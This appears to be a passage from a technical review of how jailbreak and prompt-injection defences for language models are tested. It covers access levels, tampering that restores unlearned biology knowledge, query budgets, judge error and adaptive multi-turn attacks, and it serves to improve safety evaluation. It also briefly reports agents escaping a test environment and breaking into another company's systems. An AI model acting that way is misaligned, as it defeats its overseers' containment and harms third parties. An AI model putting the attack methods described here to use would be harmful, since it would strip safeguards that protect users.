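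Gradient search works much better on images than on text. A small change to a pixel gives another valid image, so an attacker can follow the gradient in tiny steps. Text consists of separate tokens, so the attack has to represent each token as a point in a continuous space, compute which direction would help, and then jump to a real token nearby. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny movement, but the jump may be large. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend searching over text directly. Gradient attacks also require a lot of computation. The standard version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix.

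In Li and colleagues' 2024 study, people with only a chat window were far more successful attackers than six automated methods, two of which used the model's weights. A harness that allows access to gradients adds little to a test if the gradient attack is weak, so anyone who claims robustness to white-box attackers should also run the best text-only attacks.

### Two attackers with the same score

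Extra access appeared to make no difference to the attacker's success in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a study of prompt injection. Shkolnikov built a defence around an unmodified Gemma 4 26B. The model first rewrites untrusted text, such as web pages, as plain statements without commands. It then answers from the rewritten text, with a label on each source showing how far to trust it. Separate code controls the system's actions, and Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot change what that code authorises. The proof does not cover the wording of the answer, so Shkolnikov tested that. The defence held in 87% of cases both against a "white-box" attacker and against one who saw only the output.

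The defence held in 26 of the 30 scenarios behind each figure, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%. If the two sets of results are independent, the true rates could differ by about 18 points in either direction. A test would need roughly 230 scenarios per attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 13% to 23%. Thirty scenarios are enough to show that the defence can fail and that it probably stops this particular attacker at least 70% of the time, but not that extra access doesn't help the attacker.

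The white-box and output-only attackers were also more alike than their names suggest. The white-box attacker knew the defence and had a reconstructed copy of its rewriting step, but it used a language model to write every attempt instead of running a gradient search. The output-only attacker had a separate grading model to judge whether each attempt had worked, which a real attacker would lack. Shkolnikov argues that this makes the result conservative. That is true for the same attacker without the grader, but an attacker with a stronger search could still do better.

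In the same study, an attacker who could plant text in several sources at once broke none of the 30 scenarios, while an attacker limited to one source broke four. In theory, the first attacker's best attack must be at least as good as the best single-source attack, because it could use one source and leave the others alone. The difference may be chance, or the search may have handled the larger set of options badly.

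### Tests that alter the model

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access even when a system's users will never have more. With black-box access, auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and cannot test the model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With deeper access, auditors can use gradients to search for attacks, disturb the model's internal state, or fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities.

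*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, since it carries fewer risks and its results reflect how the system behaves in use. A successful prompt shows that users can reach the flaw, but when a harmful answer comes from an altered model, there may be no prompt that gets the same answer from the original.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how the two kinds of evidence relate. They made 64 versions of Llama 3 8B with eight methods for "unlearning" hazardous biology, and added one version from earlier researchers. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six attacks that changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores about 25%, for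 four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The original model scored 70%, so tampering recovered most of the lost knowledge in the first two cases. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised scores by more than 25 points. One step is too little training to teach a model biology, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights. Tamper attack resistance was the most robust method, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

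Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering can be used to estimate how well untried prompt attacks might work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Tampering therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. It is not an upper bound, because the private attack did better on five models and all 65 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter original.

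### What outside evaluators get

Developers have several reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and structure, and that they could learn to get past the safeguards by fine-tuning the model or accessing its filters. An evaluator could leak these details, misuse a model that never refuses, or carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and long evaluations can delay a release.

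Some of these risks have technical remedies. Casper and colleagues propose an API that would run gradient calculations and other white-box methods on the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave them. Such an API is hard to design because some combinations of results would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements.

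The value of deeper access depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies by four open-weight language models. They scored each detector on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Without the models' internal activations, detectors trained on 3,000 examples averaged 0.90. With activations from one internal layer, 100 examples were enough to average 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing. On kinds of lie that were absent from the training data, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access. For one kind, detectors given internal layers did worse than those given only text and token probabilities. They could have done better by ignoring the internal layers, so this is another measured result that goes against the theoretical order.

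In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only days to work and only black-box access, sometimes supplemented by the model's written reasoning. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Access was narrower still after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days without being able to query the main model involved.

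In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive this access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under the terms that one of them, Apollo Research, published in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

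GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes employee-like access as covering a company's internal systems, staff and documents. An evaluator could have all of that and still be unable to run a gradient attack, so the term does not specify an evaluator's level of access to the model. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on evaluators to disclose their methods and the nature of their access. Apollo Research has secured the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

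### An attack built on one model and sent to another

A transferred attack combines two levels of access. The attacker searches for a prompt using a surrogate model whose weights they have, then sends that prompt to a target that returns only text. Anyone can download an open-weight model to use as the surrogate, so a threat model in which attackers see only the target's text should normally include transferred attacks. Xu and colleagues explicitly allow their black-box attackers to use surrogates. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long superseded, began as gradient searches on open models. A harness can run these attacks if it accepts any text, including the apparent nonsense that gradient searches often produce.

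When a transferred attack fails, the target may be robust, or the surrogate may have been too different from it. The attacker can look for a closer surrogate, and sometimes an exact copy is available. The weights of Gemma 4 26B are public, and Shkolnikov published the defence's prompts, so an attacker could run a gradient search on a private copy of the whole system and plant the result in a web page. The rewriting step would make this harder, because gradients do not pass easily through generated text and the hidden instruction has to survive the rewriting. The study did not try this attack, which needs only text access to the real system. Leaving it out of the threat model would mean relying on attackers not to know which model the system uses, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

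### An open-weight model tested only with prompts

An attacker who uses prompt injection against another person's assistant normally cannot alter that person's copy of the model, even if the weights are public, but a user seeking harmful help can download a copy and retrain it instead of relying on jailbreak prompts. Changes to the weights therefore belong in T for misuse of an open-weight model, and a harness that only sends prompts cannot test them.

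Tests limited to prompt attacks can miss much of what tampering would reveal. The best prompt attack on Che and colleagues' rerouted model raised its biology score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. Developers have nevertheless released models without testing them against tampering. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks.

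Prompt-only tests of open-weight models are still useful. The MLCommons benchmark tested eight such models this way, and its results apply to companies that host an unaltered model and let customers send it prompts. Xu and colleagues ruled out fine-tuning and control of the reply's opening words, which is reasonable for a service that doesn't offer them. But neither test supports a claim about attackers who download the weights. The computation required is a poor reason to leave those attackers out, since the tampering attacks in Che and colleagues' study needed less of it than the leading automated prompt attacks.

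## Limits on queries, attempts and computing

An attack's success also depends on how much work the attacker can put into it. A harness may offer the right kind of access and still stop the attack too early. If the threat model allows 1,000 attempts and the harness allows ten, the test distorts the attack by running a shorter, weaker version of it. Budgets are also hard to compare across tests because testers measure them in different units.

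### Units of budget

A query is one input to the target model, and a turn is one exchange within a conversation. A restart begins the search again from a new starting point. Thirty restarts of Square Attack more than halved the score of one RobustBench entry. An independent attempt uses nothing from earlier ones. Testers may also limit computing time, money or human hours. Li and colleagues, for example, allowed half an hour of human time per request.

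Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, worked out what two well-known attacks cost per request. The 256,000 queries of Greedy Coordinate Gradient are forward passes (single runs of the network), and the attack adds 500 gradient calculations. It then sends one finished prompt, and a judge scores one reply. PAIR needs up to 60 replies from the target and 60 from the model that rewrites its prompts. A model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, so with replies of 500 tokens PAIR needs up to

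(60 + 60) × 500 = 60,000

forward passes, plus the judging. Greedy Coordinate Gradient therefore takes over four times as many forward passes, but PAIR gets up to 60 times as many chances to produce a reply that the judge counts as harmful.

Some conversation tests allow far less. The smaller budget in *MT-JailBench* is ten exchanges with the target per request. These ten exchanges can't be converted into an equivalent share of 256,000 evaluations, because an attacker can run the evaluations on a private copy of an open-weight model, where the target's operator can neither see nor limit them, while all ten exchanges reach the target.

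Beyer and colleagues found that most papers report an attack at a single budget, usually the one that gave the highest success rate within the researchers' resources. This can make an attack seem to need more computing than it does. Greedy Coordinate Gradient is considered inefficient partly because people run it with its default settings, but it can succeed fairly often with far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate.

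Changing attacks' budgets can change which one succeeds more often. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests. A fixed template succeeded on 32% of the requests with one reply per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it could collect up to 25 replies per request from five separate searches. When both attacks could collect at most five replies per request, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The new limit also left the rewriting attack with one search instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

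Nguyen and colleagues also suggest sending the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, as a simple control. Without this control, a tester may credit the attack with successes that came from repeating the request.

### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose that every attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

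1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of success.

The formula applies to one request at a time. If a test has m requests and the ith falls with probability pᵢ per attempt, the expected share that falls within k attempts is

(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Putting the average of the pᵢ into the first formula generally gives a different answer. The table shows four invented sets of requests, all with an average success rate of 2% per attempt:

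| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request falls 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half fall 4% of the time, half never | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 10 in 100 fall 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 in 100 always fall, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, any spread in the probabilities lowers the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within k attempts, so the share is highest when the probabilities are equal. The lowest possible share is the single-attempt rate. A measured rate of 2% therefore implies only that between 2% and 87% of the requests would succeed within 100 independent attempts, even if the measurement is perfect. Testing ten attempts per request would not reliably predict the result at a hundred either, since the top two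 rows differ by about one percentage point at ten attempts and by 38 at a hundred.

Repetition helps an attacker only if the attempts can turn out differently. As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, this requires some randomness in how the attack writes its prompts, in the target or in the target's defences.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without any jailbreak in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 requests to five small open-weight models. They first collected a single reply to each request, with the model choosing the most likely token at every step. They then randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request without changing its wording.

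| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B look almost equally safe after one reply per request, but they are 37 points apart after 10,000. The models' order can also change as the number of replies grows. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B until about 1,000 replies per request, and to more after that.

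Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of k harmless replies with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% error rate would, over 50 tries per request, count about 39.5% of requests as broken when none were. Over 10,000 tries, an error rate of one in 10,000 would be enough for the judge to count 63% as broken. The judge that Angell and colleagues used flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its error rate on Olmo's replies must have been below one in 10,000 if its errors were spread evenly over the requests. Its error rate may have been higher on the other models.

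In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 100 times each. With one reply per request, no request succeeded under any of their three scoring methods. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% under a check for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. Repetition did elicit harmful replies, but more than half of the increase under the refusal-phrase check, the weakest method, was probably false.

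### Predicting large budgets from small samples

Collecting ten thousand replies to every request would cost too much in most tests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate success at large budgets from fewer attempts. The obvious method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. This underestimates success because a request with no successes in the sample gets a predicted probability of zero at any budget. If attempts on a request really succeed 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

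Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the probabilities are distributed over all requests together. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β, and choose the values that best explain the observed numbers of successes. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If U(n) is the share unbroken after the n attempts that the testers actually made, the prediction for a larger budget N is

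U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tried this with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 requests. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, randomly changing the letters of a prompt succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini within 1,000 attempts. The obvious method predicted 77.2% and the new one 89.4%. The new method's largest error was about six points.

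In the same experiments, another ranking depended on the budget. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1 mini, the random letter changes did worse than a trained prompt generator, but they overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. At 1,000 attempts, they led by 92.6% to 75.2%.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why extending a straight line through early results on logarithmic scales is a poor way to predict later ones. The points all come from the same sample, so their errors are related, and some points are much less certain than others. The trend may also change as attempts increase. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. This share falls from 100% at one attempt to about 17% at ten, and continuing that trend would leave 0.5% at 1,000. The true figure would be about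 5%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly than the first. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, and they use more of the sample on the requests that have proved hardest to break, since these determine the results when many attempts are allowed.

Angell and colleagues estimate rare probabilities for each request separately. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, draw k replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration by weighting each reply:

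(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's activations, so an outsider with only an ordinary account could not use it.

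All these methods have trouble with requests that might never succeed, however many attempts are made. A beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so it implies that every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a probability of zero from one of 1 in 10,000, since a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance would fail all 100 attempts 99% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

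The predictions also assume that the attacker keeps doing the same thing. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier replies. The best adaptive attack does at least as well as simple repetition, so a forecast from independent attempts may be too low. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extends forecasts to deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, assuming that users keep sending the same kinds of queries. This assumption is more plausible for ordinary users than for attackers, who will look for queries that the evaluation missed.

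### One attack, four success rates

*MT-JailBench* tested how much budgets and judges contribute to the published success of multi-turn attacks. It rebuilt five attacks in one harness and ran them on the same 159 requests from HarmBench. The attacker saw only the target's text, and one language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote the messages for every attack.

Each attack ran with two budgets. The larger one followed the attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both budgets allowed conversations of up to five turns, so comparing them measures the effect of more searching, not of longer conversations.

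The benchmark also scored each attack in two ways. One used a single judge of the type that the attack normally relies on. The other required three judges to agree. The table gives the share of requests broken on GPT-5:

| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
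| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack plans a sequence of messages in advance, then retries or goes back a turn when the replies are not moving towards its goal. In its original configuration, it succeeded on 81.1% of the requests and was the strongest of the five attacks. The smaller budget alone reduced this to 45.9%, the stricter scoring alone to 20.8%, and both together to 11.3%.

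Neither limit's effect depended much on the other, so the two reductions come close to multiplying. Adding them would double-count the many successes that either limit alone would remove. Cutting the exchanges to a fifth left 57% of the successes under the attack's own judge and 54% under three judges. The stricter scoring by three judges left about a quarter of the successes with either number of exchanges. For this attack, the choice of judge mattered more than the cut in exchanges.

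X-Teaming and ActorBreaker succeeded much less often under the smaller budget, because both normally start again with a new plan when the previous one fails. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell by less than six points under the smaller budget but by 59 under the stricter scoring. Crescendo writes each message in response to the conversation so far, and its success rate changed little under either limit.

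The ranking of the attacks therefore depends on the query budget and the scoring. Under the attacks' own judges, the smaller budget reverses the order of two of the ten pairs of attacks. With the large budget, the stricter scoring reverses five. When the smaller budget and stricter scoring are combined, X-Teaming ranks first and Crescendo, originally last, ranks second. Some of the remaining gaps are tiny, such as Chain of Attack's lead over ActorBreaker in the last column, which is 18 requests to 17.

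On the other three targets (GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models), Crescendo was the strongest attack under both limits. Its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank, but a difference of five points on 159 requests could easily be chance. A smaller budget cannot make the best possible attack stronger, because an attacker with 50 exchanges can always stop after ten.

The three-judge score may be inaccurate. Requiring agreement removes false successes, but it also discards a real success whenever one judge misses it. All three judges were the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions, so they may share some errors. There is better evidence that certain judges overrate certain attacks. The judges from the Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door papers generally gave similar results, but on Foot-in-the-Door's own attack, the Chain of Attack judge counted fewer than half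 as many successes as the Foot-in-the-Door judge.

The "small budget" also changed several limits at once. For Chain of Attack, it meant fewer exchanges, one planned sequence instead of three, and at most three rewrites per retry instead of five. It is unclear from this experiment which of these changes caused the 35-point fall.

*MT-JailBench* also tested how well attacks used a given budget. Swapping parts between attacks showed that the part that writes the messages made the most difference. The paper then combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying, and compared this combination with both original attacks on 21 models, with up to 20 exchanges per request. The combination beat both on 19 models. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 38.7% of requests, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming, according to one judge. Crescendo did better on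 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Two tests with the same budget can therefore differ widely in how thoroughly they search.

The message writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming each had 15 complete runs. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved slowly and ended at about the same rate. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that Crescendo's was much better. For some requests, the attacks failed in all 15 runs.

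### Whether a high cost counts as security

Researchers disagree about what a defence has achieved if an attacker can break it only with a lot of effort. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large computing resources and ask whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can depend on computation, as it does in encryption, where an attack would need more computing than anyone can supply. But they argue that a defence does not offer this kind of security if it can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors, which an attacker can rent.

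*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that a defender should aim to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can manage, instead of seeking perfect robustness. It borrows the term "work factor" from classical security, where it means the effort needed to breach a system. If one model falls after ten queries and another after 100, a test with a budget of 100 queries gives both an attack success rate of 100%, even though the second model took ten times as many queries to break.

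*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the same reasoning to novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It proposes measuring how many harmful requests a novice can get answered for a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards, and estimating how long novices will keep trying. On this view, safeguards can prevent most of the harm from novices even if an expert could break them.

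*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures cost as the money an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a field. In the simplest case, where each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is c/p. At one cent per attempt, reducing p from 2% to 0.02% raises that cost from 50 cents to $50. The leaderboard's attacker instead screens candidates cheaply, then pays to verify the promising ones. The leaderboard also reports the cost without screening, which shows that the cost of breaking a model depends on the attacker's method as well as the model.

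There are good reasons to care about cost. Few real attackers have unlimited resources, and a rise from 50 cents to $50,000 would stop many of them. But three difficulties make claims about cost weaker than they look:

- A test finds the cost of the cheapest attack that the testers tried, and a cheaper one may exist. The measured cost is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker must spend, whereas the defender wants a lower limit. Nobody can establish that by running more attacks, for the same reason that failed attacks cannot prove robustness.
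- Attackers can share their results. If a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $10 each, and those who copy it may pay nothing.
- Prices fall. Cheaper computing or a better search method can make an old estimate obsolete without any change to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues are therefore right that a defence does not stop an attack if a day of computing defeats it. They leave the efficiency of strong attacks to later work, and their results do not refute the more modest claim that the defence increases the computing an attack needs. Similarly, the successful attacks in their online competition prove that people can break the defences, but more than 500 people took part, so the attacks do not prove that one person could do it in an afternoon.

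The unit of the budget determines which of these claims a test can address:

| Budget measured in | Claim that the test can address |
|---|---|
| Queries or independent attempts | What an attacker can achieve before the operator's limits take effect |
| Turns | What can happen within one conversation of that length |
| Restarts | Whether a search failed only because it began in a bad place |
| Computing time | What an attacker with a copy of the model, or a close substitute, can achieve on given hardware |
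| Money | Whether an attack is affordable at current prices |
| Human hours | How far people with a given level of skill get before they give up |

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in one score by giving less credit for a success the more calls to the target the attack needed. In its tests, this lowered the scores of Greedy Coordinate Gradient by 7.0 to 8.7 points and left those of a single-step attack unchanged. It recommends reporting the new score beside the ordinary one. A curve of success against budget is more informative than either score, because readers can look up the budget of the attacker who concerns them. The new score also depends on how large a discount the researchers choose.

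Converting one unit into another requires assumptions about the product. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds 2% of the time and that an operator bans any account after five attempts. An attacker with one account then has about a 10% chance of success on a request, compared with 87% for an attacker with 100 attempts. If the attacker can open 20 accounts, the chance returns to 87%. How well the ban protects the product therefore depends on what an account costs and whether the operator can link the 20 accounts. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider may find it easier to filter an attack that sends many similar prompts than one that sends a single polished prompt. A harness that sends queries straight to the model tests neither the ban nor the filter, so its success rate per query doesn't show what the attack would cost against the finished product.

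## Fixed attack sets and attacks designed for the defence

A large budget is of limited use if a harness accepts only attacks written before the defence existed. Many tests of language models still work this way, using a static attack set that the testers fix before they examine the defence. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed or optimised against the defence under test. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) call adaptive attacks the canonical way to evaluate robustness, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence.

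### Who moves last

When a test uses a fixed set of attacks, the designers of the defence can study the set, build something that stops those attacks and publish a low attack success rate. Once the defence is in use, attackers respond to it instead. The defence stays the same until its next update, and attackers can study it for as long as they like before choosing what to send.

The order alone can decide the result. In an invented example, there are two possible attacks and two possible defences, and the table gives the share of test cases in which each attack succeeds:

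| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0% | 90% |
| Attack B | 90% | 0% |

If the published set contains only attack A, the designers choose defence 1 and report 0%. An attacker who then examines defence 1 uses attack B and succeeds 90% of the time. In general, if s(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defence d,

max_a min_d s(a, d) ≤ min_d max_a s(a, d).

The left side is the result when the designers respond to the attack (0% in the example), and the right side is the result when the attacker responds to the defence (90%).

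A set containing both attacks would have exposed the weakness in either defence. If testers could list every attack in T, an attacker would gain nothing by moving last. But when the target is a language model, T includes almost any text, so a static set covers only a tiny part of it, and designers have a strong incentive to make their defences do well on that part. Limited attack sets cause the same problem in training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that models trained on such sets quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

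Keeping the test set secret stops designers from fitting a defence to the attacks, but it doesn't fit the attacks to the defence. Suppose that the designers in the example pick a defence at random and then face a secret test containing one of the two attacks. The attack success rate will be 0% half the time and 90% the other half, for an average of 45%. That is a better estimate than 0%, but it is still only half of the 90% that an attacker can achieve by choosing the attack after seeing the defence.

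Shkolnikov's prompt injection defence held in 94% of cases on a held-out set that was run only once, and in 87% under adaptive attack. A defence would be expected to hold less often under adaptive attack, but the adaptive test was small enough that the true rates could be equal.

### Replies, budgets and stored attacks

An attacker can adapt an attack to a defence without seeing any replies. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes injected instructions from documents and tests it against an attacker who knows its algorithm and settings. That knowledge is enough to prepare the attack, which plants two passages in each document, both written to get past the filter.

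PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt after every failure, but it searches in the same way whatever the defence. Its prompts are fitted to the target, which is better than a static list, but the search may never produce the kind of change that would defeat the defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise tests that run generic searches like this without adapting them to the defence.

The benefit of reacting to replies is also easy to confuse with the benefit of more attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li kept the 21 scenarios, the attackers, the targets and the scoring the same. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. But 15 rounds also give an attacker 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success in every scenario, 15 attempts would succeed in about 14% of scenarios without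 any reaction to replies.

In a cleaner comparison, Wallace and colleagues gave one attacker model the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or in sequence with access to the earlier results. The sequential attacker broke more test cases, and its advantage was clearest with many queries.

Stored attacks are a harder case because many of them were adaptive when they were written. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with a public library of successful jailbreak prompts. After its release, the success rate of one group of these prompts against OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, even though the prompts were unchanged, probably because OpenAI had patched the weakness.

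The same thing has happened to prompt injections written by people for the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that these injections now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their automated attacker, with up to 320 queries per scenario, still succeeded on 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested. It succeeded on 99 of 100 against three leading open-weight models.

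These figures do not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the scenarios differed too. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model may resist less than obviously harmful ones, and they switched off Gemini's external defences. A second experiment is more informative. They attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with up to 150 queries per scenario and varied only the store of strategies that the attacker could consult:

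| Strategies in the store | Success with Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker | Success with Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 65% |
| Collected against an older Gemini model, then frozen | 27% | 66% |
| None at first, with new successes added during the test | 39% | 95% |

The old strategies helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one. Strategies learned from the current target helped both much more. Part of this gain comes from a larger effective query budget, since queries made in early scenarios could also help the attacker in later ones. A real attacker can do the same, but a harness that resets the attacker after each test case prevents it.

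### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned that defences need adaptive tests. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking, give "a false sense of security". In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues published a study of adaptive attacks on image defences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits them with establishing that testers must measure a defence against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. The attacks that broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere and other defences excluded from RobustBench followed this practice.

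Nasr and colleagues argue that testers forgot the lesson when attention moved to language models. Testers reused prompts that had worked on earlier models or ran generic attacks with small budgets. In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on eight defences against prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight.

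In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences. Every attack repeated the same four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the method. The attacks fell into four families:

- Gradient attacks. The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and only on one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding high scores. The attacker model read the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It then ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.
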